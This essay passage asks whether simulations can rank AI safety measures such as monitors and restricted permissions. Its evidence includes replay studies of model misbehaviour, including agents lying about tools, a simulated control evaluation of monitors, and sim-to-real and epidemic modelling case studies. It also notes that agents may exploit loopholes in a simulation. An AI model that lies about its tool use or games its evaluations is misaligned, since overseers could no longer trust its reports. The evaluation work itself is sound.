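Only OpenAI has access to its private conversations, so the team also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough for choosing a product.

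In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. For each of 18 kinds of misbehaviour, they ranked the models by their WildChat rates and by their real rates. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the other twelve. WildChat conversations are mostly short, so they contain little that resembles an agent's work.

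They also used WildChat to rank models from four developers and compared the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that searches for serious misbehaviour in invented conversations. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models, but neither was measured in real deployment. Sheahan and Carroll warn that both methods may be measuring general quality, such as how often a model makes things up, rather than the rare and serious behaviour Petri is meant to find.

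### Forecasting a model isn't forecasting a safeguard

OpenAI's study compares successive models, so it doesn't answer the company's question. A new model changes what an agent tries to do, while a safety measure changes what happens afterward, including whether the agent tries again, how staff react to alerts, and which jobs people stop giving to agents. The main experiments regenerated a single reply, so they didn't capture these later effects. The team found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but only in early tests of how often models misbehave, which provide little evidence about how agents respond to being stopped.

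*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) is about software companies that test changes offline before releasing them. It says that an offline test is a sufficient basis for a decision only if its measured *effects* have predicted real effects across many past changes of the same kind as the new one. A record of forecasting model releases therefore doesn't show that a simulation can compare monitors with permissions.

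A company could build its own record by checking the simulation's predictions against past changes to its safeguards. If the simulation correctly predicts whether harm rises or falls after each of five separate changes, coin flips would match that record only one time in 32. If it gets four of the five right, coin flips would do at least as well 6 times in 32, so one mistake makes a short record much less convincing. The 13 cases in OpenAI's study are weaker evidence than 13 separate changes would be, because they come from only three changes of model.

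Replay could still estimate how often a new model attempts harmful actions, and the company could replace the 0.5% in its simulation with that estimate.

### How to score a ranking

If real results do become available for several measures, the company needs a way to score how well the simulation ranked them. The usual choice is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of measures and *d* is the difference between a measure's simulated rank and its real rank. The score is 1 if the simulated ranking matches the real one exactly and −1 if it is completely reversed.

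This treats every swap of neighbours as equally bad. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score called the mean maximum rank violation, which accounts for the size of the mistake. For each option, it takes the largest difference in real performance between that option and any other that the simulation ranked on the wrong side of it. It then averages these differences over all the options, so 0 is perfect.

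Suppose five safety measures let through 15, 16, 20, 21 and 30 harmful actions a month in real deployment. The table shows scores for three imperfect simulated rankings of these measures. The last column shows the extra harm from choosing the measure ranked first in simulation instead of the best one.

| Mistake in the simulated ranking | Rank correlation | Mean maximum violation | Extra harm per month |
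|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the best two (15 and 16) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Swaps the worst two (21 and 30) | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Puts the third-best measure (20) first | 0.7 | 2.8 | 5 |

Rank correlation is the same for the first two mistakes. The mean maximum violation differs between them, but it is worst for the second of the three mistakes, which wouldn't affect a company that buys only the top measure. So the company should report the last column as well.

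When only a few measures are ranked, a good score can easily be luck. Of the 120 possible orders of five measures, 5 score at least 0.9 and 8 score at least 0.8, so a random order reaches 0.9 about 4% of the time. With two measures, a random order gets a perfect score half the time.

### Robots that slid along walls

Robotics researchers have scored simulated rankings in this way for years, because they can run the same task in a simulator and on a real robot. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine programs that steer a robot to a given spot in a room. They loaded a 3D scan of a real laboratory into a simulator called Habitat and ran the same routes in the laboratory and the simulator, for 810 runs in total.

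Nearly all the programs succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their success on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. On a second measure, which also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.60, and the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of programs in the wrong order.

One cause was that simulated robots slid along walls when they hit them, a feature borrowed from video games, and the programs had learned to use this to take shortcuts. A real robot stops when it hits something. Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off and tried different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting, which had no random movement error, raised the correlation for success to 0.84 and cut the number of misordered pairs to five. Real robots never move exactly as commanded, but the researchers suspect that they modeled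 this error incorrectly, in which case adding this realistic-looking detail made the simulator worse.

They chose these settings using the same nine programs and real runs, so 0.84 measures how well the simulator could fit those results, not how well it would rank a new program. As the sliding flaw suggests, agents trained or repeatedly tested in a simulation may learn to exploit its mistakes. A safety measure can then look good or bad because of a loophole that doesn't exist outside the simulation.

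Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. They approximated the real world by tuning the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements, pasting photographs of the real background behind it, and matching the colours and textures of objects. Across six control programs and three types of task on one robot, simulated and real success rates had an average correlation of 0.92, and the mean maximum violation was about 6 percentage points. Three of the six were the same program at different stages of training, and the barely trained version was easy to rank near the bottom.

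The researchers also used the simulator to make a prediction before testing it on the real robot. In simulation, one program was very sensitive to the look of the robot's arm and another much less so. They then wrapped the real arm in several kinds of gift paper, and the first program's performance again dropped more. The result is small, but this is the strongest kind of check because nobody had tried the change on the real robot when the prediction was made.

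SIMPLER predicted real results less well for newer programs. *AutoEval* (2025), a system for testing real robots with little human help, found that SIMPLER's accuracy depended on which program was being tested. One program usually managed to put a toy eggplant in a sink in reality but did very badly at it in simulation. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) then compared three simulators on five newer programs, changing the lighting, the layout, the wording of instructions or the objects. The average rank correlation with the real robots was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM, a newer simulator.

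Those averages combine very different results. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five programs matched the real ranking perfectly when the wording changed, but its rank correlation was zero when the lighting and other visual features changed. Some of the disagreement may come from the real results, which are based on only five attempts per program for each task and type of change.

The same study supports checking several patterns at once. On the real robots, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes of layout, while wording and visual changes mattered much less. REALM reproduced most of this pattern and also ranked the programs most accurately. In VLA-Arena, layout changes hurt performance most, and SIMPLER didn't test unfamiliar objects. Three simulators are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a simulator would rank programs more accurately if its robots fail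 for the same reasons as real ones.

More recent scores are higher, at least for simple tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.98 with 752 real attempts at picking up objects, but its result for opening and closing things is much less certain. *X2Real* (2026) reports an ordinary correlation of 0.96 for general handling tasks and 0.74 for all its tasks. That figure seems to compare different tasks for a single program, so it measures how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard, not which program is best.

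### A light that was still on

In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) checked individual verdicts instead of averages. They had a simulator judge commands to turn home lights on or off, then sent the same commands to real lights and watched them with a camera. The simulator judged all 240 trials successful. The number that failed in reality depended on the definition of success.

| What counts as success | Real failures out of 240 |
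|---|---|
| The system has confirmed completion when the agent checks | 240 |
| The home's software shows the new state when the agent checks | 20 |
| The camera sees that the light has changed by then | 42 |
| The light is right once it has had time to settle | 0 |

The agent checked the lights within a fraction of a second, before some of them had responded. This hardly matters for a lamp, but the company could have the same problem with its monitor. If the log records that the monitor stopped a transfer, but half the file had already been sent, comparing the simulation with the log would show perfect agreement and miss the half that got out. The camera was useful because it didn't depend on the software under test.

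Zhan and colleagues then added a second simulator. It never disagreed with the first on a case that both could evaluate, and both passed 21 trials out of 120 in which the camera recorded a failure. Simulators can agree because they miss the same failures.

They also tried to predict which passes would be false. They used earlier trials to estimate the risk for each kind of command and check, then applied those estimates unchanged to a new setup in which opening a door switches on a lamp. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In all 11 test sessions, their estimates scored better than a simpler forecast that ignored the type of check.

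In the last eight sessions, however, an even simpler method, looking up how quickly each device had responded before, had a Brier score of 0.03 against 0.09 and did better in seven of the eight. Those sessions all took place on one day with the curtains controlling the light, and six of them produced identical results, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent tests. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the lookup works best when conditions stay the same and that their own method may do better when conditions change, which is plausible but untested.

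### No field test of a ranking of safety measures

No published study appears to have ranked AI safety measures in a simulation and then checked that ranking against harm in a real deployment. The closest is *Simulated Control Evaluations* (Olmo, Zhang and Tracy, 2026), which predicted an agent's safety under each of five monitors to within about 3.6 percentage points. Those predictions were checked against actions carried out in a test environment, not a real deployment.

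The obvious way to get a real-world result is to try the top-ranked option on part of the real work. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a paper on checking business AI systems, proposes sending perhaps 10% of live traffic to the version that did best in offline tests. The current version handles the rest, and the system switches back to it automatically if results get worse.

This would be slow for the company. If the monitor and permissions each handle 10% of the tasks, they let through an average of 1.5 and 2 harmful actions a month, respectively. By the earlier formula, it would take about 38 months to have a 95% chance of seeing the better one ahead. Even if the company split all the tasks equally between them, it would take about eight months, and by then the company would probably have changed its model.

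The company can test a more detailed prediction much sooner than it can compare the totals. In the version of the example with separate catch rates, the monitor is good at stopping leaks and permissions are good at stopping deletions. With half the tasks under each measure, the simulation predicts 1.25 leaks and 6.25 deletions a month under the monitor, and 7.5 leaks and 2.5 deletions under permissions. These gaps are large compared with the noise, so if the catch rates are right and the two halves don't share files, a single month has roughly an 88% chance of showing both differences in the predicted direction. Two identical measures would produce the same pattern about a quarter of the time, so the company should run the test for two or three months. If permissions turn out to let through fewer leaks than the monitor, the simulation has a catch rate badly wrong.

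## Simulation results that changed after scrutiny

Nobody has compared a simulated ranking of AI safety measures with harm in a real deployment, so the most useful evidence about how such rankings go wrong comes from simulations that other researchers re-examined. In each of the six cases below, a simulation produced a clear result, but its sign, order or size changed when someone checked it.

### Smallpox: vaccinate everyone, or only contacts?

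In 2002 the US government was preparing for a smallpox attack by terrorists. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) planned to find and vaccinate each patient's contacts, and to vaccinate everyone only if that failed. Vaccinating contacts is called ring, traced or targeted vaccination. Edward Kaplan of Yale and two MIT colleagues, Craft and Wein, simulated targeted and mass vaccination in a city of 10 million.

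Three researchers simulated a smallpox attack that infected 1,000 people. They assumed that each patient infected three others and named half of their contacts, and that 5,000 nurses were available. In the simulation, 560 people died under mass vaccination and 110,000 under traced vaccination, in which nurses find and vaccinate patients' contacts (CIDRAP News, *Study says mass vaccination far better than targeted response in smallpox attack*, 2002). Starting with tracing and switching to mass vaccination after 28 days led to 4,680 deaths. In the model, the vaccine works only within three days of exposure. When nurses reach contacts too late, the new cases add more names to the queue, and the nurses fall further behind. Mass vaccination ranked first for nearly all the parameter values the researchers tried.

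Four months later, *Containing bioterrorist smallpox* (Halloran, Longini and colleagues, 2002) reported much better results for targeted vaccination. Halloran and colleagues simulated a community of 2,000 people with households, schools and playgroups, and one to five infected attackers. If nobody had immunity left from childhood vaccination, deaths were only about twice as high under targeted vaccination as under mass vaccination. If older adults still had some immunity, targeted vaccination led to fewer deaths. It also prevented more cases per dose in every scenario. Halloran and colleagues attributed the difference from Kaplan's results to how people mix. In Kaplan's model anyone can infect anyone, whereas in theirs people mostly infect those they live or study with.

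Kaplan's side replied by running their own model with Halloran's inputs. The lecture slides *Vaccination Policy in the Large and in the Small(pox!)* (Kaplan, 2026) give the results as deaths per 1,000 people.

| Policy and starting point | Halloran's model | Kaplan's model |
|---|---|---|
| Mass vaccination after the 1st case | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Targeted vaccination after the 1st case | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| Mass vaccination after the 25th case | 13.7 | 17.8 |
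| Targeted vaccination after the 25th case | 28.2 | 33.9 |

With the same inputs, the two models give fairly similar results and rank the policies in the same order, so mixing can't explain why one team found a 200-fold difference and the other a twofold one. Kaplan attributes the gap to population size. Tracing starts only when new cases appear, so if it fails to contain the outbreak, deaths grow with the number of people available to infect. Under mass vaccination, by contrast, deaths depend mainly on how many people the attackers infected at the start.

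The published figures fit this explanation. Kaplan's 110,000 deaths in a city of 10 million equal 11 per 1,000 residents, almost the same as Halloran's 10.9. Under mass vaccination, Kaplan's 560 deaths equal 0.056 per 1,000, about a sixteenth of Halloran's 0.9. But Halloran's community started with 5 to 25 times as many infected people per resident.

The reply was convincing about mixing, but both models contained another assumption that favoured mass vaccination. Ferguson, Keeling and colleagues (2003) pointed out in *Planning for smallpox outbreaks* that patients in both models caused nearly all their infections before the rash appeared. Each patient infected roughly three people, 2.5 to 3 of them before the rash. New estimates from a well-observed outbreak in Africa were 0.16 out of 6.9. The timing matters because health workers can recognise and isolate someone with a smallpox rash, but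 can't easily find someone who doesn't have one yet.

Ferguson and colleagues cite analyses with the new estimates in which isolation and ring vaccination, where feasible, nearly always led to the fewest deaths and were never much worse than mass vaccination, a reversal of the earlier order. They also thought it was a mistake to look for a single best policy, and recommended preparing several, with agreed triggers for moving to a stronger one.

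Martin Meltzer, a health economist at the CDC, pointed out the problem to CIDRAP News the day after its first report. He said that, historically, less than 20% of transmission from smallpox patients had occurred in the first three days, but he hadn't tested how much this would change the result. Running Kaplan's model with that one number changed could have shown this months before Halloran's paper came out.

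Kaplan still favours mass vaccination, partly because it would be the less harmful mistake. Vaccinating everyone when tracing would have been enough causes a few extra deaths, while relying on tracing when it fails could be a disaster. This is a good argument if tracing can fail that badly, which depends on the disputed assumption about the rash.

Both sides criticised a third study, in which Bozzette and colleagues assumed that each patient would infect only 0.1 others under ring vaccination. Kaplan calculates that even a perfect policy could have reduced deaths by only another 10% in that model, and comments, "It is dangerous to evaluate a policy by assuming it works". The hospital sweep is circular in the same way.

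Models that produced the same ranking could still differ widely in the size of the outcomes they predicted. When Kaplan gave his model the same inputs as one from the Brookings Institution, 0.6% of the population died in his model and 6% in the Brookings model. Modellers later formed a working group to compare their simulations on shared scenarios. According to *Smallpox Models as Policy Tools*, the group agreed on scenarios and outcomes fairly easily, but found it harder to agree on parameter ranges.

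### School closures in CovidSim

In March 2020, Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London used a simulation called CovidSim to advise the British government. Their Report 9 predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything, and compared combinations of measures such as isolating patients, distancing and closing schools. Much of the comparison was about peak demand for intensive-care beds, which hospitals were about to run out of.

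Rice, Wynne and colleagues at Edinburgh reran the model and published the results in the *BMJ* that October, as *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*. They followed the epidemic through later waves and counted total deaths. Closing schools still reduced the first peak, but adding closures to some of the other measures increased deaths in the long run. Whether closures helped or harmed therefore depended on the outcome measured and the period covered.

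An invented town of 100,000 people, half young and half old, shows how this can happen. The epidemic ends once 60,000 people have had the disease, which kills 0.1% of the young people it infects and 3% of the old. With schools open, 40,000 young and 20,000 old people catch it, and 640 die. If schools close for a few months and then reopen, fewer people catch it in the first wave, but fewer young people become immune, so the later wave infects more old people. If 30,000 young and 30,000 old people catch it in total, 930 die.

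The Imperial group's Report 9 had already warned that, without a vaccine, more successful temporary suppression would lead to a larger later epidemic. Rice and colleagues also assumed no effective vaccine, but Britain began vaccinating people two months after their paper came out. This meant that a measure that only postponed infections into 2021 could still save lives.

Other simulations have differed on whether school closures reduce or increase deaths. *The Effects of School Closures on Influenza Outbreaks and Pandemics*, a 2014 review, describes a model in which closures could reduce deaths by up to about 17% or increase them by almost 10%, depending on when they started and how long they lasted. The model assumed that children out of school would spread the disease more at home and in the community, where they met people more likely to die of it. *Estimating the impact of school closures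 on the COVID-19 dynamics* fitted a different model to data from 74 countries between 2020 and 2022. Its median estimates ranged from 73% fewer deaths in Thailand to 7% more in the United Kingdom. The claim that school closures save lives is therefore too broad without a country and a date.

In *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) examined how uncertain inputs affected CovidSim's predictions. They identified the 19 most influential of the program's 940 parameters. Using variance-based methods such as Sobol indices, they found that the relative uncertainty in the output could be up to three times that in these inputs. The predictions also matched observed deaths poorly, so they concluded that better parameter values alone wouldn't fix the model. Their analysis weakened the case for a precise death toll much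 more than the claim that an uncontrolled epidemic would kill very many people.

Critics had meanwhile attacked the code as too messy to trust. Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, ran the public version in June 2020 and reproduced the main results of Report 9 with small differences. This was a useful check, but it showed only that the program produced the published numbers, not that the modellers had chosen the right horizon or that 19 important inputs were correct.

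### Axelrod's punishers, after a million generations

The political scientist Robert Axelrod asked in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986) how a group can keep its members from cheating when nobody is in charge. His simulation has 20 agents. When an agent cheats, it gains 3 points and each of the others loses 1. Any agent that sees the cheating can punish it, which takes 9 points from the cheater and 2 from the punisher. An agent's boldness determines how readily it cheats, and its vengefulness is its chance of punishing. Every four rounds, the high scorers leave more copies of themselves in the next generation, with occasional random mutations.

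Punishing cheaters lowers an agent's own score, so agents that leave it to others do better, and Axelrod concluded that the norm against cheating would usually collapse. He then added a metanorm, under which agents also punish those who saw someone cheat and let it pass. He ran this version five times for 100 generations each, and the norm took hold in all five runs. He concluded that metanorms can prevent cheating if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

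Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rewrote Axelrod's program from its published description and ran it 1,000 times for a million generations each. After 100 generations the norm was nearly always in place, as Axelrod had found, but over the long run it usually collapsed. More runs of the original length would have increased confidence in the wrong long-term result.

The norm collapses because it nearly eliminates cheating. The remaining cheating happens only when almost nobody is likely to see it, and anyone who does see it and fails to punish is also unlikely to get caught. Vengefulness then brings no advantage and drifts downwards, and after a while boldness becomes advantageous again.

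This explanation led Galan and Izquierdo to predict that, surprisingly, the norm would be more likely to survive if cheating were more tempting. Agents would cheat a little more often, giving the others more occasions to punish those who let it pass. When the researchers raised the reward for cheating from 3 to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs.

They also tried assumptions that seemed at least as reasonable as Axelrod's:

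- **Weaker metanorms.** They divided the cost and the penalty of punishing a non-punisher by ten, since people may grumble at a latecomer but seldom at a colleague for not grumbling. The norm collapsed quickly.
- **Fewer mutations.** With a tenth as many, the norm collapsed much sooner and the collapse was more stable.
- **A different way of choosing parents.** When the program picked two agents at random and copied the higher scorer, the norm was almost certain to collapse. Axelrod had never claimed that the exact copying rule mattered.

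Under the original payoffs, an agent can gain at most 3 points in one round by cheating, but it can lose 171 if everyone punishes it and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others.

Galan and Izquierdo defend looking at the long run against the objection that no society keeps the same rules for a million generations. They point out that the model doesn't specify how long a generation is, so nobody can say whether 100 of them is a short or a long time in a real society. They add that we hardly need a simulation to learn that metanorms might delay a collapse, but testing the claim that metanorms can prevent one permanently requires studying the long run. The 100-generation result is still correct for anyone who needs the norm to last only that long.

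They don't present any of this as a criticism of Axelrod, because no researcher in 1986 had enough computing power to do it. Axelrod himself had argued in 1997 that others should rebuild published simulations from scratch, since some results would turn out to be mistakes.

### Nuclear winter: a smaller drop, then a longer one

*Nuclear Winter*, published in 1983 by Turco, Toon and colleagues, including Carl Sagan, estimated how much smoke and dust a nuclear war would put into the air and how much sunlight that would block. For wars of several thousand megatons, it found that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25°C, or about 30 to 40 degrees below normal. Its climate model had only one dimension, height, and no winds, seasons or oceans. The paper acknowledged that heat from the oceans would make the cooling milder.

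Thompson and Schneider used a three-dimensional model that included these factors. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986), they argued that the cooling would be much smaller, closer to a nuclear autumn, and that the most apocalyptic conclusions had become very improbable. The original team replied with a new assessment in 1990. For a full-scale war in summer, they now expected average drops of 10 to 20 degrees over land in the northern middle latitudes, with larger drops in some places. This was roughly half the cooling they had first predicted, but they still claimed it would be a catastrophe.

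Later work made the problem look worse again, because the cooling lasted longer. Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007) simulated 150 million tonnes of smoke from a nuclear war with a modern climate model that included the upper atmosphere. In the simulation, sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it so high that rain couldn't wash it out. The world cooled by an average of 7 to 8 degrees and was still about 4 degrees colder after ten years. Most models of the 1980s were too simple, or stopped too early, to show this.

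For a large war, the predicted cooling held up, but its depth and duration changed. Results for a small war vary more. Several climate studies assumed that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, used by India and Pakistan, would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and found global cooling of more than 1 degree. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos (2018) also simulated the fires. In their model, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and the effect on the climate was slight. Robock's group objected that the fires were unrealistically weak because the simulated area contained too little fuel, and the Los Alamos group defended its choice.

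This dispute concerns an input to the climate models. Running five different models with the same 5 million tonnes of soot would test how they simulate its effects, but would provide no evidence that this much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. We can be confident about the direction of the effect when a war produces so much smoke that plenty would remain even if the estimate were far too high. With a small war, the same relative error could reduce the effect to almost nothing.

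### Does it help to know how strong your rival is?

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model is a set of equations, so readers can check the result by hand.

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much each team minds losing. When *e* is 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

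The paper compares three situations. With two teams, the winner's safety in each is as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

- Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own: *s* = *μ*/(2*e*)
- Each team knows only its own: *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*)
- Everyone knows both: *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability

The last formula follows from the other team's choice between overtaking and letting the leader win. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and its chance of winning without a disaster is then equal to that safety level. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore better for it whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader can't be any safer than that and stay ahead.

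Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that the risk increases as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Averaging the formulas over all possible capabilities gives the following chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

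Ignorance is safest in both columns. But telling teams about their rivals raises the risk in the first column and lowers it in the second, so even the original equations don't support the conclusion in every setting.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager re-examined the result. The original model assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. In theirs, a lead only improves a team's chances, and they varied how decisive a small lead is. They found that when capabilities are revealed, teams that are close together cut corners to get ahead, while teams that are far apart can relax, and the second effect may outweigh the first.

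The last formula shows both effects. With *e* = 0.5, a leader who is ahead by 0.05 chooses a safety of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster, while one who is ahead by 0.5 can be completely safe. Whether openness helps on average depends on how often each kind of race occurs, which the equations don't determine.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman don't seem to have published a reply. Their narrower claim, that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous, is still correct. But a government deciding whether to make AI companies disclose their capabilities would need their broader claim, which didn't hold up.

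### The AI 2027 timelines model

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might take over AI research and become superhuman during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. One model behind the forecast extrapolated the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI can complete 80% of the time.

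The forecast depended heavily on the shape of the growth curve. In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. The model also allowed superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite after five years, wherever it started.

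A superexponential curve like this one makes the forecast insensitive to the data. Suppose the milestone is a task of one working month, about 167 hours. With a constant doubling time of six months, an AI that starts at one hour reaches the milestone in 44 months, and one that starts at one minute takes 35 months longer. On the superexponential curve, the second AI takes only 13 months longer, so a 60-fold error in measuring today's AI would move the date by about a year.

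In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, much of which attacked this curve as poorly justified. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response, praises the critique and says that its own author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code, but had missed several of the other problems.

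Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked titotal's draft for errors. Lifland had also released an updated model on 8 June, before the critique came out, and titotal agreed that the update dealt with some of the objections but thought most still stood. The forecasters' main defence was that publishing a flawed model lets others see the reasoning and improve on it, which is more or less what happened.

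They later replaced it with a new model, the AI Futures Model, but the dispute about the curve continued. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed two "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons: nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough to automate coding, and people disagree about superexponential growth, which leads to vastly different dates. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

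The dates moved in both directions:

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for the scenario, with later medians |
| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | That median moves to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown |

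The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone, reached when a company would prefer AI alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. The results in the last two rows therefore changed more than the dates suggest.

Evidence about current AI progress was also mixed. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later revised that figure to about 75%. Then the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a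 factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the original scenario.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model had assigned a probability below 4% to a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. They responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. When they also required a match with an estimate for May, the date moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They listed possible reasons why the model had gone wrong, but couldn't decide between them.

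The new forecast can't be scored yet. Its return to 2027 doesn't vindicate the curve that titotal criticised, because the forecast now rests mainly on METR's estimate instead. The critique also doesn't show that powerful AI must be far away, since a bad argument for an early date isn't evidence for a late one.

A ranking of safety measures can depend on a date like this. A measure that takes two years to set up may be better than a weaker one that is ready in a month if a superhuman researcher arrives in 2030, but useless if the researcher arrives in 2027.

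### The check that would have exposed each problem

This section includes these six cases because their results changed, so they can't show how often simulations fail. A fair estimate would need a sample of simulations chosen before anyone knew whether their results held up. Even in that sample, errors in simulations that nobody re-examined would look like successes.

What the cases can provide is a list of causes. Extra runs with new seeds would have exposed none of them.

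| Case | What changed | Main cause | Check that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Order of mass and ring vaccination | Nearly all infection happened before the rash | Vary the share of infection before the rash under both policies |
| CovidSim | Sign of the effect of school closures on total deaths, and size of the predictions | Focus on the first peak, and uncertain inputs | Count deaths over several horizons, and vary the important inputs together |
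| Axelrod's norms | Sign of the long-term result for metanorms | Short runs, extreme payoffs and an arbitrary copying rule | Run for longer, and try other payoffs and copying rules |
| Nuclear winter | Size and duration of the cooling, and possibly whether a small war matters | A one-dimensional climate model, and uncertain soot | Use a three-dimensional model, and vary how much soot rises |
| AI races | Sign of the effect of revealing rivals' capabilities | A conclusion broader than the equations, and a rule that any lead wins | Map the result over enmity and capability, and let the leader sometimes lose |
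| AI 2027 | Forecast date | A weakly supported growth curve, then an unexpected speed-up | Change the starting time horizon and the curve, and see how far the date moves |

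## What justifies a claim that is only directionally right

A simulation can be badly wrong about the size of an effect and still get its direction right. Scrutiny cut the predicted cooling after a large nuclear war by about half but did not change its direction. The order of the smallpox policies, however, reversed. Some errors in a rough simulation affect all safety measures alike, so they cancel when the measures are compared. People who rank measures with such a simulation often defend it on these grounds, but other errors do not cancel, and a short formula shows which do.

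### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Let *t* be a measure's true effect, here the percentage of harmful actions it prevents, and let *s* be its effect in the simulation. Suppose that

*s* = *k* × *t* + *e*

The number *k* is the same for every measure, so it represents errors they share. The number *e* is an error specific to one measure. Subtracting the simulated effect of restricted permissions (P) from that of the monitor (M) gives

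*s*<sub>M</sub> − *s*<sub>P</sub> = *k* × (*t*<sub>M</sub> − *t*<sub>P</sub>) + (*e*<sub>M</sub> − *e*<sub>P</sub>)

If the monitor really is better and *k* is positive, the simulation ranks it first as long as *e*<sub>P</sub> − *e*<sub>M</sub> is smaller than *k* times the true gap. The table shows this for true reductions of 70% and 60%.

| What the simulation gets wrong | Monitor | Permissions | Ranked first |
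|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 60 | Monitor |
| Halves both effects | 35 | 30 | Monitor |
| Adds 15 points to both | 85 | 75 | Monitor |
| Adds 15 points to permissions only | 70 | 75 | Permissions |
| Halves both, then adds 6 points to permissions | 35 | 36 | Permissions |

The last row shows that understating every effect can make a simulation's ranking less reliable, though people tend to think of such simulations as cautious. Halving the effects also halves the gap between them, so an error of just over 5 points can reverse the order, whereas before it took more than 10.

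The condition that *k* is positive can fail too. If a simulation scores measures by counting reported incidents, a measure that detects more incidents may look worse because it raises the count. The same error then affects every measure, and the whole ranking is reversed.

Whether an error is shared depends on the measures being compared. If the company has 100 harmful actions a month instead of the assumed 50, both measures let through twice as many and their order stays the same. An error in how many of the 50 are leaks is specific and could change the order, because the monitor is better at stopping leaks and permissions are better at stopping deletions.

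A sign claim (that a measure helps or harms) can tolerate more error than an order claim (that one measure helps more than another). The simulation would have to understate the monitor's effect by 70 points to make it look useless, but by only just over 10 to rank it below permissions. However, an error that adds 15 points to every measure's effect could make a worthless measure look helpful, even though it wouldn't change the order of the measures.

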